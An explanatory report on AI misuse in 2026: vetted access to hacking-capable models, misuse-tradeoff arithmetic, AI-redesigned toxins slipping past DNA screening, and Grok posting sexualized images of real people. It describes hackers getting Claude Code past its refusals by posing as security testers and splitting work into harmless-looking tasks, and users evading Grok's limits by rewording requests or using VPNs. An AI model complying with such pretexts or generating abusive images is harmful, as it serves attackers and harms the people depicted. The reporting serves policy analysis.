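Also on June 26, OpenAI said that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only government-approved customers could use it, about 20 at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks and did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. About two weeks later, copies of Sol with reduced safeguards took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default.

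Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on September 30, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). Google first gave the model to a very limited group of testers, mostly concerned with cyber defense. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would expand access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Google opened Argon to everyone on October 13, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

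The thirteen-day delay gave defenders little time to repair software. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source programs took an average of two weeks to patch, so a defender who found one with Argon on the first day might only just have patched it by the general release. The delay probably did more to help Google test its own safeguards.

In November Anthropic went further and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. The pause has no fixed end date, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. The pause is separate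 from the six-week delay in training the next model, which *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports does not affect models already on sale.

By this time the restrictions on existing models had changed. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, and vetted organizations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the two share the same underlying model. Vetting therefore determines which of Anthropic's customers may use that model with fewer safeguards.

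### Who gets access

Anthropic has published the most detailed criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, introduced in October:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious code, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
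| Red Team Access | Organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission, to test them | Writing exploits, simulating attackers | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The riskiest authorized tests | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also give a legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show, for example, an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document its recent work. The US government helps review every application for the highest level.

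These checks establish who applicants are and whether they do security work, but not what they will do with the model, and a dishonest employee of an approved firm would pass. Anthropic therefore normally keeps records of what participants do, and it can withdraw their access. It also requires them to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days, since a stolen key gives the thief the victim's privileges.

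Google runs a similar scheme for its specialized hacking-defense models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, and bars partners from sharing or reselling access. Priority goes to governments, critical infrastructure operators and makers of widely used software. The program launched on September 2 with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

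### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into steps called the misuse chain. A person first needs the capability to carry out the misuse, which usually takes more than an AI system. The misuse then causes harm, and other people respond. Society can intervene at any step. For hacking, a developer can withhold the model or filter its answers, a software maker can patch the flaw so that the attack fails, and the police can arrest the hacker.

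Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later steps because people who act later know more. A question about how best to break into a certain network could come from a criminal or from a consultant the owner hired, and the model's developer often can't tell which. Once somebody has broken in, the answer is fairly clear. Most criminal law works this way, punishing crimes after people commit them.

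They still think restricting a capability is justified when the later steps don't work well enough, when the harm would be very large, or when a developer can target the restriction precisely. They give nuclear weapons as an example of the first reason, since defense is difficult and retaliation is dangerous. Hacking-capable models fit the first two reasons fairly well. Maintainers patch slowly, foreign hackers seldom end up in court, and an attack on widely used software could affect millions of people. But patching can get faster, so this reasoning supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one.

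Nearly all these measures depend on structured access, such as running the model as a service. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were released without it, and a user could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A developer that runs the model as a service can also review a customer's behavior over many requests, which reveals more than any single request. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating people who repeatedly produce suspicious material, or reducing their access.

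### The misuse-use tradeoff

To judge whether a restriction is worth its cost, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each group:

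Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses affected ÷ % of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

The second ratio follows the paper's equation, although one sentence in the paper inverts it. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys.

If a model has one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, its value ratio is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5, so the model does more good than harm even without a filter. A filter that stops 90 percent of misuses and 1 percent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 90. Multiplying the two ratios gives 45, so the filter is well worth having. Yet for every 10,000 legitimate uses, it blocks 100 and stops an average of 0.9 misuses, or about 111 legitimate uses blocked for each misuse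 stopped. Almost everyone the filter blocks is innocent, and their complaints could be entirely justified even though the filter does far more good than harm.

Some people blocked by the filter will switch to another model. If 80 percent of blocked misusers do so and cause the same harm there, the filter's average effect on misuses falls to a fifth and the result drops from 45 to 9. The filter breaks even when about 98 percent of blocked misusers switch. If 80 percent of blocked legitimate users also find an equally good model, the result returns to 45, but the harm prevented and the loss to legitimate users are both only a fifth as large.

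The same invented numbers help to explain the events of June:

| Restriction | Value ratio | Targetedness ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that stops 90% of misuses and 1% of uses | 0.5 | 90 | 45 |
| The same filter, when 80% of blocked misusers switch to another model | 0.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Shutting down the model for everyone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blocking one type of request for everyone, with one misuse per 100 uses | 50 | 1 | 50 |

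A shutdown stops all legitimate use and all misuse, so its net effect depends only on how the benefit of the first compares with the harm of the second. On these numbers, taking Fable 5 offline for everyone would have done twice as much harm as it prevented. A complete block can still be sensible for one dangerous type of request, such as writing an exploit, if misuse makes up a larger share of those requests. Anthropic blocks much of this work by default but lets security professionals apply for an exception, which should recover some of the legitimate use.

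The ratio is less helpful for choosing between two restrictions, because a stricter filter can have a lower ratio but a higher net benefit. If a stricter filter stops 99 percent of misuses but also blocks 2 percent of uses, the ratio falls from 45 to about 25. If each use is worth one unit, however, the net benefit per 10,000 uses rises from 4,400 units to 4,950 − 200, or 4,750. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 may likewise have been worthwhile, despite the extra false alarms.

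The real inputs are largely unknown. If a misuse did 50 times as much harm as a use does good, instead of 5,000 times, the original filter would score only 0.45. A company that wants to sell a model and an official worried about an attack could each choose a plausible number that supports the decision they prefer.

### Hackers who posed as defenders

AI companies have caught criminals and spies using their public models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. This group divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude they worked for a security firm testing a client's defenses.

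Claude could not check that story, but a reviewer who asks for a business registration and proof of past work might expose it. These cases therefore support identity checks for the most dangerous work. They also support structured access, because Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts.

The companies' misuse reports are weaker evidence that filters work, since the hackers they describe had got past the filters. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they decide what to publish. Someone who hacked with a public model without being detected, or who used a downloaded one, would not appear in these reports.

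### Defenders who lack access

Safety filters also block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Anthropic's Defense Access now explicitly covers such investigations. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and the agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over a single weekend, so a company needs to apply before it is attacked.

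Small organizations are the least likely to have done so. In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Many small businesses leave security to an outside firm, which needs separate approval from Anthropic to use its access for clients. The firm can't yet get approval for a product that lets clients query the model themselves.

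Access is also a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. A security company without access has to compete with rivals that have it, and some of those rivals helped launch Project Glasswing.

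The government's choices have been harder to understand than Anthropic's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described similar uncertainty about the White House's "trusted partner" program, which gives companies access to advanced models before the public gets them.

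A company has reason to keep quiet about how it monitors its customers. Anderljung and Hazell point out that misusers can evade a detection method more easily if they know how it works, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera they know about. This risk of evasion hardly justifies secret rules about who can become a customer. A defender who doesn't know the rules can't prepare an application or challenge a refusal.

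The June directive had a different problem, because nationality is a poor indicator of whether a person is a hacker. The directive cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees but could have left an American criminal with access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, but they would not have made the restriction much better at identifying people who would misuse the model.

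Access control suits these models much better than open-weight ones, judged by the five questions. Testers can measure hacking ability before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Developers can withdraw a model within hours. They have commercial reasons to release it, but selling access to selected customers brings in some of the revenue, and in June the government gave them a stronger reason to hold back. Misusers adapt by lying about who they are, finding jailbreaks or changing models. The restrictions also affect many people who meant no harm, particularly when officials apply them to a whole model or nationality.

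### What defenders repaired in the meantime

Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls early access an "adaptation window" in which trusted defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. The window helped some of them. In an update on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not give the total number of vulnerabilities that its partners had fixed.

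Repairs to open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
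| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

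The real situation is probably somewhat better. Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers may sensibly leave minor flaws for later. However, only 75 of the 530 vulnerabilities that Anthropic considered serious and had reported by May 22 had a patch. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it was still early in that period, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

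Anthropic has also found many more possible flaws than it has reported, partly because people first have to confirm each one. Of the 1,752 that it and outside firms had checked by May, about 91 percent were real. The security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had heard about fewer than 10 percent of Anthropic's findings. It also identified 18 flaws that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. If other people were finding the same flaws, attackers could have found some of them too.

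The shortage is mostly of people to check and repair code. Companies that scanned their own software with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More time helps volunteers only if they have hours to spend on repairs. Anthropic donated $4 million to help with this, far less than the $100 million it provided in free use of a model that mostly added to the list of repairs.

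On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The first took a little over five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on British government hacking tests, came out in November. That month Anthropic counted 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, though many of them may be of little use to an attacker. Seven months of early access gave Mozilla and other organizations with enough engineers time to repair many flaws, but many volunteer maintainers had barely started.

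## Screening DNA orders for proteins designed with AI

Software that checks orders for custom-made DNA often failed to recognize dangerous proteins that an AI tool had redesigned. Researchers at Microsoft began to study this weakness in October 2023, and after ten months of confidential work, most of the software's developers had a repair. There were only a few developers, and their products shared a single weakness, so they had an easier job than the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Iteration is not supposed to help against deliberate misuse, but these repairs were to a checkpoint outside the AI system.

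### How companies check DNA orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein can send the DNA sequence that encodes it to a company that makes DNA to order. The company ships the DNA within days, and living cells can then use it to build the protein. The same service could supply the gene for a toxin. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately. Suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s.

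DNA suppliers use software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches for further review. They also consider who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Governments list dangerous organisms and toxins, but not by DNA sequence, so industry groups have had to work out which sequences the software should flag, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains.

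The software mostly checks whether an order resembles known dangerous sequences, which works well for natural genes. However, AI design tools can now propose a protein with a different sequence that should fold into much the same shape, and may therefore do the same thing in the body. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. The software can miss such a protein because its sequence is different.

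### Why restricting AI models may not be enough

In 2021 a team that used AI to look for medicines tested whether its model could design nerve agents. In less than six hours the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The molecules included VX, a known chemical weapon, and many unknown molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The team synthesized none of them and did not openly publish their structures.

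Nobody knows how many of the new molecules would have worked. But the team used its own specialized model, so limits on who may use a large commercial chatbot would have made no difference. The protein-design tools in Microsoft's study were open source, so anyone could download them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that only a handful of biological design tools have safeguards, and that users can already undo the training-data filtering in one of them.

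A protein design is harmless until somebody makes the protein, and most people would have to order DNA to do that. Screening therefore comes between the design and the harm in Anderljung and Hazell's misuse chain. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that suppliers also learn from an order what the customer wants and who the customer is. The developer of a downloaded design tool doesn't get this information. DNA screening would not have stopped anyone from making the 2021 molecules, though, because making a nerve agent doesn't require DNA.

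### The test and the repair

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, started by using AI tools to redesign ricin, a potent toxin. With the help of two large DNA suppliers, they then ran the redesigned versions through existing screening software. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that in some cases the software flagged none of them.

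In the larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used three open-source design tools to produce 76,080 variants of 72 proteins, mostly toxins but also a few viral proteins. They gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four developers of screening software.

Two of the four screening tools initially did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the variants, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Three of the four developers then updated their software.

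| | Sequences | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | The natural proteins | Nearly all |
| Before the repair | AI variants, one of the weaker tools | About 23% |
| After the repair | AI variants, average of the tools | 72% |
| After the repair | AI variants judged more likely to work, average of the tools | 97% |

The two results after the repair differ because many of the variants would probably not work as proteins. The researchers used software to predict how each variant would fold, and counted those that kept nearly the right shape as more likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the repaired screening tools flagged 97 percent of that group. Some news reports described the remaining 3 percent as a share of all the variants, which makes the tools sound better than they were. However,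 there is little danger in missing a variant that doesn't work.

A high average can also include a weak tool. If three tools caught 99 percent and the fourth caught 91 percent, the average would still be 97 percent. A supplier may use only one tool, so its protection depends on that tool's result.

### What computer tests leave unknown

Wittmann and colleagues did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so they don't know whether any of the variants is toxic. The 3 percent that got through may include a working toxin, or may be only nonworking proteins that the folding software misjudged. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says that laboratory tests would be an important check on the results but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

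Another team safely tested part of this by making redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describe the results as reassuring. The design tools in that experiment may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work and differ enough to get past the repaired software. This evidence is indirect, because a toxin might tolerate redesign better or worse than a harmless protein.

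Wittmann and colleagues also gave the repaired tools a harder version of the original test. Two of the four handled it without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their earlier results. One tool had flagged too many harmless sequences, which is a problem because almost everyone who orders DNA has a legitimate reason.

Schneier, a security expert, expects AI to get better at creating deadly things faster than it gets better at detecting them. The 2026 results so far suggest the opposite, but Wittmann and colleagues partly agree with him about the future. They expect screening by resemblance to work less well as design tools improve, and want software that predicts what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. As of July 2026, no such software was ready for use on real orders.

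### Who can see the data

The study's data could help someone get around the screening, so the researchers had to decide how much to publish. Some of the people they consulted wanted everything published so that others could check the work and build on it, while some wanted much less published.

The paper is public, but scientists must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, for the sensitive data or software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process. Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by how dangerous it could be, and successful applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the program running.

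IBBIS vets applicants much as Anthropic vets security professionals, but it cannot take back a file that somebody has copied. Controlled access is still better for science than the complete secrecy the 2021 team chose for its molecules, because it lets other researchers check the results.

### Why the repair was possible

The weakness was in a few products. Four developers took part, and an update to one screening tool can protect every supplier that installs it. Anthropic, by contrast, had to report software flaws to hundreds of separate projects. Microsoft says suppliers around the world have adopted the repairs, though it gives no count. But customers can keep using an old version for years, as the case of Britain's police database shows.

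The developers also had a shared test of whether an update had worked, since they could run the same variants before and after it. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update.

All the companies cooperated, probably because DNA suppliers depend on public trust and gain nothing by selling toxin genes to criminals. The paper's authors included employees of two suppliers and of the screening developers. Their involvement made the repair faster but the evidence less independent, because some of them were helping to evaluate their own employers' products.

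As is usual in computer security, the researchers kept the weakness secret until the repairs were in place. They published in October 2025, two years after they started. Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, Microsoft did not need to shame anyone into acting, and the 2026 study identifies the screening tools only by number.

Judged by the five questions, this case suits iteration surprisingly well for a form of misuse. Researchers found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. Nobody could recall the design tools, but the developers of the screening software could change it and had good reason to. A malicious buyer would adapt, but during those two years the researchers played the attacker and probably faced no real one. The remedy is well targeted, because legitimate customers can usually explain a flagged order.

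No one knows how much harm the repair prevented. Twist Bioscience, a major supplier, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to James Diggans, its head of biosecurity. Diggans thinks the number of people really trying to misuse DNA orders "may be very close to zero". The small number of referrals could mean that screening deters people or that hardly anyone tries, and Twist can count only the orders it noticed. A cheap check against a harm as large as a deliberate epidemic may be worthwhile even if it almost never catches anyone.

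### Suppliers and machines that the repair does not reach

Repairing a screening tool doesn't help at companies that don't use one. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through. That concern limits how far regulators could follow Gender Shades in publishing each company's results.

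Benchtop synthesizers pose a different problem because they make DNA inside a laboratory, so the user may not need to order it from anyone. Manufacturers can check who buys a machine, but that check doesn't show what people will make with it years later. Manufacturers can also build screening into the machines if they are required to.

DNA suppliers cannot prevent some dangers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned that too much attention to software flaws could distract from governments' secret weapons programs, Ticong reports. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that a dangerous pathogen need not start with made-to-order DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

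### The law in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation.

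The policy also puts NIST, the agency that tests face recognition, in charge of standards and has it simulate attacks on both screening tools and suppliers. This would turn Microsoft's one-time exercise into a regular, independent audit. It also partly answers Karnofsky's worry that laws are hard to revise, since NIST can update a test without a vote in Congress. But the policy doesn't guarantee NIST the money, and Endy points out that the agency's funding is uncertain and that it has a lot to do in a very short time.

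The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The rules also exempt benchtop machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the government encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it.

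| | Who has to screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers, in stages until October 2027 | Loss of certification for suppliers and of funding for researchers |
| European Union | Nobody yet; a proposed law would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there | Proposed audits, and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
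| Britain | Nobody; guidance from 2024 asks all suppliers to do it | None |

The European Commission proposed its law in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. Britain's guidance is quite demanding, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. The guidance asks them to verify the customer's identity for every order and have regular customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

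Two bills in Congress could close much of the gap in American screening. The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen its orders, and would test that screening with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Americans buy roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

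In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies can easily support this, because the duty falls on another industry. The manufacturers' support is more informative because they would have to follow the rules, though those that already screen would also like their cheaper rivals to bear the same cost. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could entrench the largest suppliers. Free screening software would reduce that problem, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes one example, which also works on benchtop machines.

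## Grok and sexualized images of real people

DNA suppliers gain nothing from a criminal's order, so they had good reason to repair their screening. X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had less reason to stop its users from misusing xAI's chatbot, Grok. Starting in late December 2025, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. In early January, X's head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the site's history. The users acted deliberately, but xAI had chosen which requests Grok would carry out.

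### From a new feature to millions of images

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and sharing a fake sexual image of someone used to require finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and then posting it somewhere. On X, a user could instead reply to somebody's photo with an instruction, and Grok's public account would post the altered picture in the same thread.

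xAI had already given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. The editing feature arrived on X on December 29. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the feature exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of The New York Times report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

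Several groups estimated how many of these were sexualized. The Times used one AI model to identify images of women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, extrapolated from a random sample. Fortune reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed a single day of Grok's posts. The research group AI Forensics published an early count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

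| Who counted | What they examined | Share of images | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images, January 1–7 | At least 41% sexualized women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, December 29–January 8 | 65% sexualized men, women or children | 3 million in 11 days |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours of posts | 85% sexualized | 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | No total |

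CCDH's sample of 20,000 images was large enough that chance adds little uncertainty to its total. The 65 percent has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images out of three million. The margin is proportionally much wider for children, because CCDH found only 101 sexualized images of them in the sample. Scaling up from those images gives an estimate of about 23,000, with a plausible range from 19,000 to 28,000, assuming that CCDH judged every age correctly.

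CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the users' requests, the original photos or whether people had consented. Some users, like Musk, wanted such a picture of themselves. The totals therefore measure sexualized images, not victims. They also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

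Even the lowest estimate far exceeds anything researchers had seen before. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

### What testers found after each restriction

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell a lot. Payment also makes users easier to identify, which might discourage some of them. But subscribers can still ask for the same pictures. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit that covered 43 incidents and criticized X for making money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

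X announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood. The Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rule also didn't apply to Grok's app or website.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had said the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to Malwarebytes. Five days later, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could be due to chance. The reporters wrote their prompts to resemble abuse, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary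 users got such images.

Fontana and colleagues' study is better evidence on that point. From February 19 to March 27, they sampled Grok's public conversations and were able to analyze 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and one of the researchers checked them all. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

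Three percent is much lower than CCDH's 65 percent, but CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't measure how much the restrictions helped. Still, the difference is probably too large for definitions alone to explain, and the restrictions most likely reduced the abuse in public posts.

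The study suggests how X could have reduced the abuse further. Only about 5 percent of the abusive conversations involved a request for swimwear. Users more often asked for other changes to clothing, pose or setting, and many of these requests look harmless without the photograph. A keyword filter will miss them, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the pictures, before Grok posts anything.

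X could also have acted against individual users. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each. By then only subscribers could generate images through Grok's public account, so the nine were presumably paying customers. X had said in January that it permanently suspends accounts over illegal content. It could have identified these nine users without a better filter, although some of their images may have been legal and banned users can open new accounts.

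X also blocked the feature in countries where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some governments banned Grok altogether, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). A country block depends on where the user is, so it gives little protection to a woman in London if someone requests the picture from a country without the block. Users can also get around it with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

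These limits did not remove images Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct link could still view it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found explicit AI-generated images of famous women still hosted on Grok's platform.

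### Whether xAI was ignorant or indifferent

xAI may have released the feature without realizing how people would use it. In early January Grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. That sounds like a company that has discovered a mistake. But the post came from the chatbot's own account, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote or approved it.

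The misuse was foreseeable. Websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and on January 5 a European Commission spokesman said it was "not the first time" that Grok had produced such output, Fortune reported. A safeguard was also technically possible, since competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the prompts that Reuters gave to Grok.

xAI also seems to have put little effort into finding out about the risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, looked at the annual risk reports that European law requires of X. None of the three reports so far had assessed Grok, although it was built into the site. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" and still rated its spread as low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle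 concludes that the company removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

The small team and the incomplete reports don't quite prove this. A company that employs three people to look for harm may well not know about it, though it has chosen not to look very hard. The timing is stronger evidence. The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5, so the company knew about the problem by that date at the latest. It waited three more days before limiting the feature and another six before restricting subscribers. The Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women per day before the first limit. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT completely within five days of releasing it, and xAI could have switched off image editing in hours.

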